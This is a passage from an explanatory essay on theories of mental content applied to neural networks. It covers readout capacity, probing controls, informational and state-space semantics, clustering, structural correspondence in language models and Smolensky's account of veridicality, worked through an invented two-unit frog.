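divisions, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Four patterns over two units give 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14, and over three units 2(1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16. The patterns must be in general position, which for two units means that no three lie on a line, for three units that no four lie on a plane, and so on.

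Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the result by adding one pattern at a time. In the frog's case, a line can divide the patterns for three of the objects in all 8 ways. Each of these divisions is still possible when the fourth pattern is added, with the new pattern on one side or the other. If the dividing line can pass through the new pattern, a slight shift either way puts that pattern on either side, so the division counts twice. This is true of six of the eight divisions, so a line can divide the four patterns in 8 + 6 = 14 ways.

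The formula contains only the number of patterns and the number of units. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) points out that where the patterns lie doesn't matter, as long as they are in general position. If we replaced the frog's activations with random numbers, they would almost certainly support just as many readouts.

A readout from a layer of 1,000 units has 1,001 adjustable numbers, counting the threshold, and can divide any 1,001 patterns in general position into two groups in every possible way. Finding a readout that separates dogs from cats across 800 pictures is therefore no evidence that the layer carries information about dogs, because a readout would exist for any other labelling of those pictures. With 2,002 patterns, a readout can make half of all possible divisions, which is why Cover put its capacity at two patterns per adjustable weight. With 2,202,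 it can make only about one in 100,000, so a readout that succeeds on that many pictures, or on pictures not used to find it, is good evidence that the layer carries information about dogs. Even then, there are more than 10^600 divisions of the 2,202 patterns that a readout could make.

Real data may allow fewer divisions. In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) show that the number falls when the data have few independent ways of varying, because the patterns are then usually not in general position. For example, if the frog's third unit always carried the average of the other two, the four patterns would still lie on a plane and the number of divisions would stay at 14.

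So a successful readout alone shows at most that the pattern contains information that something could use, not what the pattern means.

### Which readouts count?

Counting only the readouts that the network itself makes would leave one for the frog and exclude the other 13, but it would leave many in a larger network. Every unit in the next layer forms its own weighted sum, so a layer that feeds 1,000 units has 1,000 readouts, and later layers combine those. Williams and colleagues come close to counting only the network's own readouts when they describe a feature as something that a network uses to carry out a task, but they doubt that there is one true way to break a network into features. Sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding features, yield more or fewer of them depending on the experimenter's settings, and researchers have no principled way to choose between the results. Williams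 and colleagues would let the choice depend on whether one wants to predict, control or understand the network. That is sensible for choosing what to measure, but if the choice of vehicle settles the content, then content also depends on what the researcher wants.

Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, proposes that clusters of activation patterns carry content, and that a layer's inputs and outputs both help to determine their content. In the frog, the pattern for the fly is closest to the pattern for the twig, and the pattern for the beetle is closest to the pattern for the shadow, so clustering alone would give the wrong groups for feeding. The patterns in a network that had learned to find prey might well cluster in a way that suits feeding better.

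Another restriction is to allow only simple readouts, because a receiving unit can't yet use anything that takes more than a weighted sum to extract. A readout that could also multiply could subtract 1 from the sum of the frog's activations and multiply the result by their difference, which gives 0.12 for the fly and the shadow and −0.12 for the beetle and the twig. No straight line can make this division, and the readout does most of the computation needed to make it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, make the general point that if a representation loses no information about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. However, networks may encode useful properties in ways that no weighted sum can extract, and later layers may then extract them. Even the simplest readouts can also still make all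 14 straight-line divisions in the frog.

### Arbitrary labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to test how much of a probe's success is due to the probe itself. They used ELMo, a 2018 language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from its vector. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. They reasoned that a probe could learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

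| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums only | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes do about equally well on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on meaningless tags. Which layer seems to represent parts of speech better can also depend on whether we measure accuracy or selectivity. With weighted sums, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

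Critics soon questioned what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control is too unlike the real task. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that only the probe can learn arbitrary tags. Accuracy on those tags dropped substantially when the probes worked from a random model, so accuracy also depends on the representation. Presumably it depends on how easily a probe can tell which word a vector stands for. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) nevertheless built a control task of this kind, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as a way to tell whether a representation genuinely encodes a property.

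Such a control can expose a category that the probe has merely memorised, but it can't be used to choose between two categories that both affect the pattern. The frog's four objects can be labelled in 16 ways. The best straight line gets all four objects right for 14 of these labellings and three out of four for the other two, so it averages 96.9%. The readout for prey scores 100%, so its selectivity is only about 3 points. With thousands of objects, selectivity would be much higher, but it would be just as high for "fly or twig", which the difference between the units tracks perfectly.

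### Meaning as the greatest shared information

The psychologist Marius Usher and the philosopher Chris Eliasmith offer a way to choose. On their theories, a state represents whatever it shares most information with. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, set out Usher's version, which comes from *A statistical referential theory of content*, as two conditions. State Rᵢ represents Sᵢ if and only if

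P(Rᵢ | Sᵢ) > P(Rᵢ | Sⱼ) for every other kind of thing Sⱼ, and

P(Sᵢ | Rᵢ) > P(Sᵢ | Rⱼ) for every other state Rⱼ.

The first condition compares things in the world, and requires dogs to set off the "dog" state more reliably than wolves or fat cats do. The second compares states. Dogs may also set off a "mammal" state, but a dog is more likely to be present when the "dog" state is active than when the "mammal" state is, so the "dog" state is the one that represents dogs.

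The direction of the first conditional probability matters. Aizawa (1994), in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, describes an earlier theory by Dan Lloyd, on which a state represents whatever is most probable given that state. On Lloyd's theory, a firing in the debris pond, where 83% of the detector's firings are at debris, would mean "debris", whereas on Usher's theory it means "insect".

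As before, the plastic pellet ties with the fly on the first condition, so strictly the pattern represents neither. Artiga and Sebastián discuss a proposal by Robert Rupert, who holds a similar theory, that a state can represent two things if they set it off about equally often. The pattern would then represent both flies and pellets, and the theory could not distinguish a frog that keeps mistaking pellets for flies from one whose concept covers both.

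Artiga and Sebastián illustrate this with a predator that avoids both honeybees and droneflies, which are harmless but look like bees. Suppose that 60% of each set off its alarm state. If bees then evolved to look slightly less like typical bees, a larger proportion of droneflies than of bees would set off the alarm, and on Usher's theory it would come to mean "dronefly". The theory then couldn't explain why the predator backs away. By the same reasoning, if pellets always produced the frog's pattern and flies occasionally failed to, the pattern would mean "pellet". Artiga and Sebastián also object that such theories make content depend on how common things are, so that killing some bees could change what a frog's state means. This objection doesn't apply to the first condition, which compares the *proportion* of bees and of droneflies that set off the alarm, because killing bees at random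 leaves both proportions unchanged.

Usher accepts that a state's content can change when its responses change. In experiments by Freedman and colleagues, cells in monkeys' prefrontal cortex that had learned to respond to cats changed their responses after the task changed. As Usher describes it, the cells now respond to animals with long legs and therefore represent such animals, regardless of what they responded to for most of their history.

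### Populations of neurons

Eliasmith's theory starts from population coding, in which many neurons jointly represent a quantity. His example in *Neurosemantics and Categories* (2005) is a group of cells in the parietal cortex that encodes how far an object is to the left or right. An investigator estimates the position by multiplying each cell's activity aᵢ by a fixed number dᵢ, its decoder, and adding the results:

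estimated position = Σᵢ dᵢ aᵢ

The best decoders bring the estimates closest to the true positions over the whole range of inputs. This readout gives a number instead of a yes or no, but it has the same problem of multiplicity, since other decoders could extract the square of the position from the same cells. Eliasmith answers that a population represents the quantity from which all the other decoded quantities follow. If two quantities follow from each other, he prefers the one that belongs to a useful scientific theory, which here is position rather than its square.

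The rule is less helpful with the frog. The sum and the difference of its activations don't follow from each other, and only the pair of activations yields both. Even if we count only the sum, because the frog uses nothing else, we still have to say what the sum stands for, and biologists use both "prey" and "small dark moving thing".

Eliasmith treats a state's referent, the thing it is about, as a separate question. He defines it as the set of causes outside the nervous system on which the state statistically depends most over all stimulus conditions. This gives him an answer to the disjunction problem. Suppose a cat sets off someone's "dog" state. At that moment the state depends most on the cat, but over all conditions it depends most on dogs. The cat is most closely tied to the person's "cat" state. So the "dog" state does not mean "dog or this cat", and applying it to the cat is a mistake.

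The frog has no "pellet" state to play the role of the "cat" state. Suppose that 400 flies, 100 pellets and 500 twigs go by, and that the pattern enters the snap region for every fly and pellet but for no twig. Whether the pattern is in the region then carries 0.61 bits of information about whether a fly is there, 0.11 bits about whether a pellet is there, and 1 bit about whether the thing is a fly *or* a pellet. The pattern depends most on the disjunction, so the frog again makes no mistake in snapping at a pellet.

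If pellets usually produced a pattern of their own, and produced the fly's pattern only at dusk, Eliasmith's theory would count the frog's snap at a pellet at dusk as an error. The theory therefore allows an animal to mistake one thing for another only if it can tell them apart under some conditions. This limit may be acceptable for frogs, but it is less so for people. Artiga and Sebastián point out that people can think about bees even if they apply the concept of a bee mostly to droneflies.

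The theory also faces the distance problem. Even if we exclude the nervous system, the frog's pattern depends at least as closely on the light arriving at the eye as it does on flies. Eliasmith's reply to this kind of worry was that a "dog" state leads to further states that ascribe properties such as being vicious, which a dog can have and a set of photons can't. This is a good reason to think the state means dogs rather than photons, but it relies on what the rest of the system does with the state. Artiga and Sebastián likewise conclude that a theory based on information also needs some notion of function.

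Shared information doesn't determine the right region either. If the four original objects are equally common, the exact pattern carries 2 bits about which of them is present, and the snap rule's yes or no carries only 1. No readout can carry more information than the pattern it is computed from, so if we look for the most informative state, we will always favour the finest distinctions, and (0.9, 0.3) will mean "fly" and (0.3, 0.9) will mean "beetle". If we start from the snap region instead, we get "prey", and if we start from the region where unit 1 exceeds unit 2, we get "fly or twig". Eliasmith accepts that researchers have to identify vehicles and referents together, revising each in light of the other. But each of these three states already perfectly matches one or two of the four objects, so we have no statistical reason to revise any of them, and the snap region stands out only because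 the frog acts on it.

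## Content from a pattern's place among other patterns

Theories based on causes, information or function connect a pattern directly to something in the world. A rival theory starts from the pattern's relations to the network's other patterns. In the frog, the straight-line distance from the pattern for a fly is 0.28 to the pattern for a twig, 0.85 to the one for a beetle and 0.89 to the one for a shadow. On the rival theory, the pattern means "fly" at least partly because of its distances from the others.

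### NETtalk and state-space semantics

The philosopher Paul Churchland developed this idea into state-space semantics. A layer's state space is the space of all its possible activation patterns. One of Churchland's examples was the hidden layer of NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in 1987 to read English aloud by converting text into a phonetic code for a speech synthesiser. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tapes of its training begin with noise, then move through babble and English-sounding nonsense to fairly good pronunciation, even of text it had not trained on.

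To see how the trained network did this, Sejnowski and Rosenberg recorded the hidden layer's pattern for each sample and measured the distances between patterns. They then used a form of cluster analysis, pairing each pattern with its nearest neighbour, joining each pair to the nearest other pair, and so on until they had a single tree. The broadest division in the tree was between vowels and consonants. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, add that hard "c" sounds fell in the same group as "k" sounds. The network's targets were individual speech sounds, so nobody had trained it to separate vowels from consonants, and it had no single hidden unit for either.

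Cluster analysis would produce a tree even from random numbers. NETtalk's tree is informative because it matches a classification from phonetics that was not used to build it.

Laakso and Cottrell list several findings in psychology that state-space semantics could explain. People largely agree about which things are similar, and they recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one. Many categories have typical and less typical members, which would make sense if the typical ones lay near the middle of the category's region of state space.

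Churchland at first gave each axis of the space its own meaning. In his simplified three-axis space for faces, each axis stood for a feature that affects how similar faces look, and a face's position along the axis represented how much of that feature it had. He thought a realistic space would need at least twenty axes.

### Fodor and Lepore's objections

Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore attacked this theory in their 1992 book *Holism*. They renewed the attack in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), after Churchland had revised the theory. One objection is that two minds can have a concept in the same position only if they share a space, which requires the same dimensions. A layer of five units and a layer of seven have spaces with different numbers of dimensions. Even two layers of five units may not share a space, because the third unit in one may do a different job from the third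 unit in the other.

Another objection is that things are similar only in some respect. If we replaced the axis for nose width in a space of faces with one for body weight, distances in the space would no longer predict which faces look alike. So the distances capture similarity of meaning only if the axes already mean the right things, and the theory has to explain how they get those meanings. Explaining an axis by its position in a further space starts a regress. Churchland could instead say that the axis for redness gets its meaning from its causal relations to red things, but Fodor and Lepore then ask why the concept of a dog shouldn't get its meaning directly from dogs.

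The theory also has to specify how much people's beliefs can differ before their concepts differ. Suppose one person thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has an axis that the second person's lacks. If every such difference changes the concept, hardly any two people share a concept. If only some differences change it, the theory needs a principle for determining which ones.

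Fodor and Lepore doubted that similarity of meaning would be of much use anyway. If Nixon is in a coma on his deathbed, his condition is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false. We could not work out when the sentence is true from a theory that assigned to "dead" only a range of similar conditions. Similarity is also lost over long chains, since each item may resemble the next in a different respect.

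### Comparing distances across networks

In 1998 Churchland proposed instead that a pattern gets its meaning from its position relative to other meaningful patterns, rather than to the axes, and from its causal relations to stable features of the environment. He relied on a method that the philosopher Aarre Laakso and the computer scientist Garrison Cottrell had developed to answer the objection about different spaces.

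Laakso and Cottrell present the same m inputs to two networks and, for each network, measure the distance between every two hidden-layer patterns. This gives m(m−1)/2 distances per network, or six for the frog's four objects. They then correlate the two lists of distances. Because the method uses only distances within each network, the networks can have different numbers of units. Rotating, shifting, reflecting or uniformly enlarging all of a network's patterns together doesn't change the correlation.

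They tested the method on 627 colour samples, which networks learned to sort into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. In the first experiment, every network had three hidden units, and they coded the inputs in four ways to imitate species with different senses. Three of the codes came from measurements of the light at 12 wavelengths. The fourth was the sample's number in the list, which carries some information about colour because the list was grouped by colour. Correlations were above 0.87 between networks that used the same code and above 0.8 between networks that used different light-based codes. The second figure is less impressive because two of the three light-based codes were already almost perfectly correlated with each other before training, and the third had a correlation of about 0.6 with both.

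The second experiment used one code based on light, now with 61 measurements, and one based on the sample's number. The number of hidden units ranged from one to ten. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task, and the rest gave these results:

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Networks with different numbers of hidden units, all using the light code | 0.934 |
| Networks with different numbers of hidden units, all using the number code | 0.934 |
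| Hidden layers and their own inputs, light code | 0.232 |
| Hidden layers and their own inputs, number code | 0.333 |
| Networks using the light code and networks using the number code | About 0.3 |

The first two rows answer the objection about different numbers of units. The next two show that the hidden layers had not simply copied their inputs. But the low figure in the last row casts doubt on the claim that creatures with different senses arrive at the same space. Laakso and Cottrell thought the most likely cause was shorter training than in the first experiment, but they did not test this. Shea describes a longer version of the study, published in 2000, which ranked the pairs of samples from closest to furthest apart and compared the rankings. All the networks with at least three hidden units arranged the colours similarly.

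Fodor and Lepore replied that Laakso and Cottrell had compared the wrong kind of space. Each axis of a hidden layer's space is a unit, and a position along it is that unit's activation, so matching patterns across layers shows at most that two networks are in similar physical states. Churchland would need a further argument that similar physical states have similar meanings.

### Two frogs with the same distances

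The two-unit frog gives some support to this reply. A second frog, also invented, has an eye that produces the same four patterns for different objects.

| What is in front of the eye | First frog | Second frog |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.1) |
| Beetle | (0.3, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.7) |
| Twig | (0.7, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.3) |
| Shadow | (0.1, 0.7) | (0.3, 0.9) |

All six distances are the same in both frogs, so the correlation between the two sets is exactly 1. But if the second frog has the same snap rule, it snaps at twigs and shadows and not at flies. The correlation depends only on the distances between patterns, not on what the rest of the network does with them. Neuroscientists now often use a similar method, called representational similarity analysis, to compare brains with networks. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that incorrect inferences about mechanism could explain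 the method's contradictory findings about how closely deep networks resemble primate vision.

The comparison also relies on labels, because Laakso and Cottrell had to know which sample produced each pattern in each network before they could match the distances. They therefore identified patterns by their causes, much as a detector theorist would. Without labels, the distances in the frog don't distinguish its four patterns, which are the corners of a rectangle. Each has one neighbour at 0.28, one at 0.85 and one at 0.89. If a pattern's meaning came only from its place among the others, all four would mean the same thing.

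Spaces with thousands of patterns are unlikely to be so symmetrical, so there may be only one way to match two of them. *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis* (Calvo Garzon, 1999) argues that this kind of similarity still allows more than one translation between networks. The paper defends a thesis of the philosopher W. V. Quine, who imagined two linguists writing translation manuals for an unknown language. The manuals contradict each other but fit all the evidence, and Quine concluded that there is no fact about what the words refer to.

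The objection about the rectangle doesn't apply to Churchland's theory, because the theory includes causal relations as well as distances. Suppose we know that (0.9, 0.3) is the first frog's pattern for a fly, and that to this frog a twig looks most like a fly and a shadow least like one. We can then identify the other three patterns by their distances from the fly pattern. This suggests an answer to Fodor and Lepore, who ask why causal relations shouldn't determine content on their own. A pattern with no causal link to its object might still get a meaning from its distances to patterns that have such a link to theirs. This answer works only if distances in the network match similarities among the objects, which we had to assume for the frog.

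Differences in belief remain a problem. Two people know different things about their grandmothers, such as their names, ages and characters, so their brain patterns for "grandmother" may lie in quite different places relative to other patterns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this objection to Calvo Garzon's later work and calls it a deep problem for any theory that defines meaning by relations between brain states.

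### Clusters as vehicles

Shea avoids this problem by using distances only to determine which states are the vehicles of content, not what those vehicles mean. The investigator takes a network that has learned to classify its training samples, plots the hidden-layer pattern for each sample the network gets right, and looks for clusters of patterns that lie close together. Each cluster is a vehicle. We can often ignore small differences between patterns in one cluster, just as engineers may treat every voltage in a computer chip from 0 to 1.4 as a 0 and every higher voltage as a 1.

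A cluster represents the property that the samples producing it share, that distinguishes them from the samples in other clusters, and that is relevant to the classification the network is learning. In NETtalk, these properties include being a vowel and being a consonant. The relevance condition also excludes contrived properties. If every sample in a cluster is red, every sample in it is also red, blue, green or yellow, but Shea holds that only properties of the kind that could figure in natural laws are candidates. Shea treats the question of what makes a property natural as a general problem in metaphysics and doesn't try to answer it.

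The main argument for the proposal is that it explains how a network can correctly classify samples it was not trained on. A new sample has its own input code and its own hidden-layer pattern, so individual patterns can't explain why the network classifies it correctly. Researchers often find that new samples fall into existing clusters. If they do so because they share a relevant property with the old samples, the network's success on new samples depends on its clusters tracking that property, which is a reason to say that the clusters represent it.

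Shea's theory allows for error, since a new sample can fall into the vowel cluster without being a vowel. It also explains failures, such as an unpublished case Shea retells in which a network learned to pick out photographs containing camouflaged tanks, then failed spectacularly on a new batch. All the original photographs with tanks were taken in the morning and all those without were taken in the afternoon, and the network had become sensitive to the difference in light.

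Relevance depends on what the outputs mean, and in a trained network that meaning comes from the person who chose the targets. Shea accepts that hidden clusters therefore have only derived content. In an animal, learning or evolution would have to give the outputs their meaning.

The arrangement of the clusters isn't part of their content, so two networks can both have a cluster for vowels even if it is near the cluster for nasal sounds in only one of them. Similarly, two people can both have a vehicle that represents grandmothers despite knowing different things about them. A high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test is therefore good evidence that two clustered networks trained on the same samples share contents, but a low score doesn't show that their contents differ.

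Shea's reason for choosing clusters over other groupings is that the next layer must treat nearby patterns similarly, whatever its weights. There is a precise limit behind this. If two patterns are a distance δ apart, the totals they give to a receiving unit can differ by at most

δ × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

where the w's are the unit's weights. For the snap rule, the square root is about 1.41. The fly and the twig are 0.28 apart, so their totals can differ by at most 0.4, and they do differ by 0.4, which is enough to put them on opposite sides of the threshold. The fly and the beetle are three times as far apart and have the same total. Nearness therefore guarantees similar treatment only for patterns that are close relative to the weights, and distance doesn't guarantee different treatment at all. So anyone who uses Shea's proposal has to check that a network's later layers respect its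 clusters, as the frog's snap rule does not.

### Structural correspondence and language models

Distances between activation patterns in a network can also match relations among things outside it. Two sets have a structural correspondence if we can pair their members so that a pattern of relations in one preserves a pattern of relations in the other. The relations may be different. For example, distances between activation patterns could correspond to distances between cities or to similarities between colours.

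Williams reviews several cases in language models. In one, Abdou and colleagues (2021) gave models such as BERT prompts containing colour words like "violet", "turquoise" and "olive", and compared the resulting patterns with a standard three-dimensional map of perceived colour. They found a modest but statistically significant match, so words for similar colours tended to produce nearby patterns. In another, Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in the activation spaces of Llama 2 and Pythia that corresponded to the order of events. Along these directions, a prompt about an event produced a level of activity between those for earlier and later events. They found similar directions for location.

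These results are interesting because many such models were trained only on text. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands, learns the statistics of the messages, and eventually replaces one of the correspondents. It can answer a message about coconuts, but, like the reader of Harnad's Chinese dictionary, it has no way to connect the word "coconut" to actual coconuts. But a structural correspondence might provide content even without causal contact with coconuts.

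However, structural correspondences are easy to find. If a unit has activations of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for four events in chronological order, those numbers also correspond to any four people ranked by height, or any four houses ranked by price. Theorists therefore usually also require that the system *use* the correspondence, and that its success depend on how good the correspondence is. The standard example is the rat's hippocampus, where "place cells" fire in particular locations, and cells for neighbouring places tend to fire together. In several models of route planning, the rat activates this network without moving and uses the links between cells to find a short path. If the links didn't match the layout of the ground, the path would be wrong.

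Williams distinguishes two ways in which a correspondence might fail to ground content in a language model. It might be a coincidence, or it might be a by-product of a correspondence with something else that better explains what the model does. For example, words for similar colours presumably occur in similar sentences, so a space that matches the colours may also match the distribution of the words. A model could succeed at predicting text because of the match with the words, and the match with the colours would then be a side effect. Williams concludes that text-based models may well represent the world beyond language, but that these correspondences alone do not show that they do. Showing this would require a task in which the model's success depends on the match with the colours themselves, and such a task is hard to find if all the model's inputs and outputs are text.

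### Do large models converge on one picture of reality?

Researchers now compare models by methods much like Laakso and Cottrell's. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, examine a bold conclusion drawn from such comparisons, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024). For each model, Huh and colleagues computed how similar its internal patterns are for every pair of inputs, then measured how well these similarities match across models. The match was closer for larger and better-performing models, even between models with different designs and models of different kinds of data, such as images and text. Huh and colleagues proposed that capable models converge because they all approximate the same underlying reality.

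Some of this agreement may be due to chance. According to Landau and Keren, Gröger and colleagues (2026) proved that the number of possible spurious correlations grows as models get larger. When they controlled for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, but more modest forms of agreement survived. They take the surviving agreement to show that models share local structure relevant to their tasks, a view they call "Aristotelian".

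Size alone can raise the similarity score between two networks. Suppose that 100 pictures go through two networks whose activations are random, with positive and negative values equally likely. We measure the similarity of two patterns by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a pattern and itself and averages 0 for two different random patterns. This gives each network a 100 × 100 table of similarities. To compare the networks, we treat each table as one long list of numbers and take the cosine between the two lists. The score is about 0.09 if the networks have 10 units each, 0.50 if they have 100, and 0.99 if they have 10,000. The larger networks have nothing more in common than the smaller ones. Their random patterns are closer to being at right angles, so both tables have 1s along the diagonal and near-zeros everywhere else. Shuffling the pictures in one network would leave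 the score almost unchanged, which shows that the agreement has nothing to do with the pictures. This effect can't explain Laakso and Cottrell's high scores, because their networks had at most ten hidden units and they left out each pattern's distance from itself.

Landau and Keren's own objection would apply even if all the measured convergence were genuine. Similar tables show that models organise their inputs in similar ways, but they don't determine what any internal state represents or which of its occurrences are errors. Two frogs of the first kind would have identical tables whether the pattern they share for flies and pellets meant "fly" or "small, dark, moving thing". Landau and Keren think the evidence is compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. To support a stronger claim, they argue, researchers would need to identify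 which states carry content and show how those states contribute to a model's success and failure at particular tasks.

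## When a network's internal states are veridical

In 1988 Smolensky proposed that a system's success makes its internal states veridical. On his hypothesis, the better the system meets its goals across a range of environments, the more veridical its internal states are, relative to those goals, as representations of the corresponding environmental states.

Smolensky counted a system as cognitive only if it meets many goals in many environments. He used "goal" to mean a condition that the system tends to keep satisfied, whether or not it intends to. A cockroach keeps its food intake, oxygen and risk of being crushed within narrow limits almost anywhere. A river also responds sensitively to its surroundings, but flowing downhill is about the only condition it satisfies in every environment.

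He singled out the prediction goal, which is to infer missing information correctly from partial information, such as the depth of an object from retinal images or the future position of a moving object. He chose it because it serves so many other goals. A system that can predict the effects of its actions can choose the actions whose effects it needs. For this goal, the hypothesis is that a state is veridical to the extent that it leads to correct predictions. When the network of rooms turned on "toilet" in response to "ceiling" and "bathtub", its state was veridical to the extent that the room had a toilet and the other features the network filled in.

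Smolensky contrasted this with logic's account of accuracy. If a system contains the formulas "p" and "if p then q", a rule that depends only on the formulas' shapes lets it add "q", which must be true if the first two are. But this doesn't explain how the system came to have a true "if p then q". On Smolensky's account, a network acquires such knowledge by learning, which extracts information from the environment and stores it in the weights. After that, the network's processing depends no more directly on the outside world than the logical rule does.

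The hypothesis doesn't explain which environmental state "corresponds" to an internal one. The frog's pattern for a fly occurs with flies, food, dark specks and a certain kind of light, all of which are present when the frog eats. So at best we can use the hypothesis to determine when a state with a known content is accurate. The problem is worse when the goal is prediction, because output activations are a correct or incorrect prediction of rain only if they already mean rain. A theory that explains content by success should therefore start from goals like feeding, because whether an insect reached the frog's stomach is a physical fact that doesn't depend on what anything means.

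### Assigning blame

If veridicality depends on how well the whole system performs, a failure can't in general be attributed to one state. Smolensky drew this conclusion and compared networks with scientific theories, which he regarded as cognitive systems with the prediction goal. Predictions test a theory as a whole, and its abstract parts are veridical only through their role in predicting what we can observe.

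For example, astronomers mispredicted the path of Uranus because their list of planets lacked Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they looked for another unseen planet, but the fault lay in Newton's theory of gravity. The failed predictions alone weren't enough to distinguish the two cases. Astronomers eventually did so by finding Neptune through a telescope and testing a rival theory of gravity. The example therefore supports a weaker claim than Smolensky's, which is that a single failure doesn't reveal which state is at fault, though further tests may.

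Anyone who trains a network has the same difficulty. The trainer can give the network the right answer but can't tell it which rule it broke. Smolensky called this the assignment of blame problem and credited it to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. He suspected that it is partly why networks need so much training, and he considered solving it one of the central achievements of learning procedures such as back-propagation.

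Suppose that in dim light a twig produces (0.9, 0.3) in the two-unit frog, the same pattern as a fly, and the frog snaps at it. A simple learning rule lowers each weight in proportion to the activation that came through it, so the first weight changes three times as much as the second. With a step of 0.3, the weights fall from 1 to 0.73 and 0.91. The twig's total is now 0.93, which is below the threshold, so the frog will ignore the twig next time. It will also ignore all flies, which produce the same pattern, but it will still snap at beetles.

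Neither weight was at fault here, because the light was poor and the eye produced a misleading pattern. "Blame" in a learning procedure measures how much a small change to a weight would reduce the error. Over thousands of cases, these changes can add up to a network that works well, but we can't tell from the blame or the changes which of the network's states misrepresented the twig.

### When inaccuracy pays

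A system can also do better by being less accurate. Suppose that 100 insects and 100 bits of debris pass a frog. Each insect it catches earns 10 points, and each wasted snap costs 1. A detector is right about an object if it fires at an insect or stays silent at debris. Here are three invented detectors:

| Detector | Insects it fires at | Debris it fires at | Accuracy | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
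| Lenient | 100 | 100 | 50% | 900 |
| Strict | 60 | 0 | 80% | 600 |
| Eager | 100 | 70 | 65% | 930 |

Smolensky's hypothesis implies that the lenient detector's states are more veridical than the strict detector's, even though the lenient detector is wrong about half of what it encounters. He could exclude the lenient detector because it is always on, and the hypothesis is about systems that adopt different states in different conditions. But that objection would not apply to the eager detector, which responds differently to insects and debris, and which also earns more than the strict detector while being less accurate.

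The penalty for missing an insect is ten times the penalty for a wasted snap, so snapping scores better on average whenever the chance of an insect is above 1 in 11. The ranking of the detectors depends on these penalties. If the penalty for a wasted snap were 4 points, the lenient and strict detectors would tie at 600, and with any larger penalty the strict one would win. On the hypothesis, anything that made snapping more tiring could therefore make the strict detector's states more veridical than the lenient one's, without any change in either detector or in what sets it off.

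A perfect detector would still score highest, with 1,000 points. A less accurate detector can outscore a more accurate one only when both are imperfect and make different kinds of mistake, but all real detectors are imperfect.

Smolensky could reply that his hypothesis makes veridicality relative to a goal, so we could weight each mistake by how much it harms the frog. With 10 points for each insect and 1 for each bit of debris, the total is 1,100. The lenient detector loses 100 points, the strict one 400 and the eager one 70, so their weighted accuracies are 91%, 64% and 94%. Ranking the detectors by weighted accuracy has to give the same order as ranking them by points, because the accuracies are calculated from the points. For the same reason, the accuracies can't explain the points. If we say that the frog ate well because its states were veridical relative to feeding, we mean only that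 it ate well because its states were good for feeding.

Another reply is that a firing might mean "worth a snap" rather than "insect". Half the objects in this water are insects, so a snap at any object gains 4.5 points on average, and on this reading the lenient detector is right every time it fires. But if we can always choose contents to fit the payoffs, no successful system will ever count as inaccurate.

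Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, discusses an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. A creature's state supposedly represents a predator as 20 feet away when the predator is 30 feet away, and the creature survives because it runs faster as a result. Shea holds that if the creature uses the state only to run, and running at that speed is the best response to a predator at 30 feet, then the state means "30 feet" and is correct. The state could misrepresent the distance only if another use gave it a different content, for example if the creature also used it to aim stones that landed 20 feet away.

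Considering other uses of the detector also gives a better defence of Smolensky. Suppose the frog uses its detector to choose between two pools as well as to catch things, and the second pool has 20 insects and 180 bits of debris. If each detector responds to insects and debris as before, the lenient one fires 200 times in each pool, so it is useless for choosing. The eager one fires 170 times in the first pool and 146 times in the second. The strict one fires 60 times and 12 times, which makes the better pool obvious. A bias that helps with one goal can therefore hinder another. Smolensky required cognitive systems to have many goals in many environments, and the more uses a state has, the less likely one bias is to suit them all. Accuracy is then a likely result of success, but it is not identical to success.

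### Does fitness beat truth?

A similar dispute concerns whether natural selection makes human perception veridical. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020) describes a common view that, because of natural selection, perception shows us structures that exist whether or not anyone observes them. *Fusions of Consciousness* quotes two philosophers who disagree. Fodor thought that nothing in biology suggests that the function of cognition is anything other than forming true beliefs. Patricia Churchland thought that the brain's main function is to get body parts where they need to be for the organism to survive, and that better ways of representing the world help only if they suit the organism's way of life.

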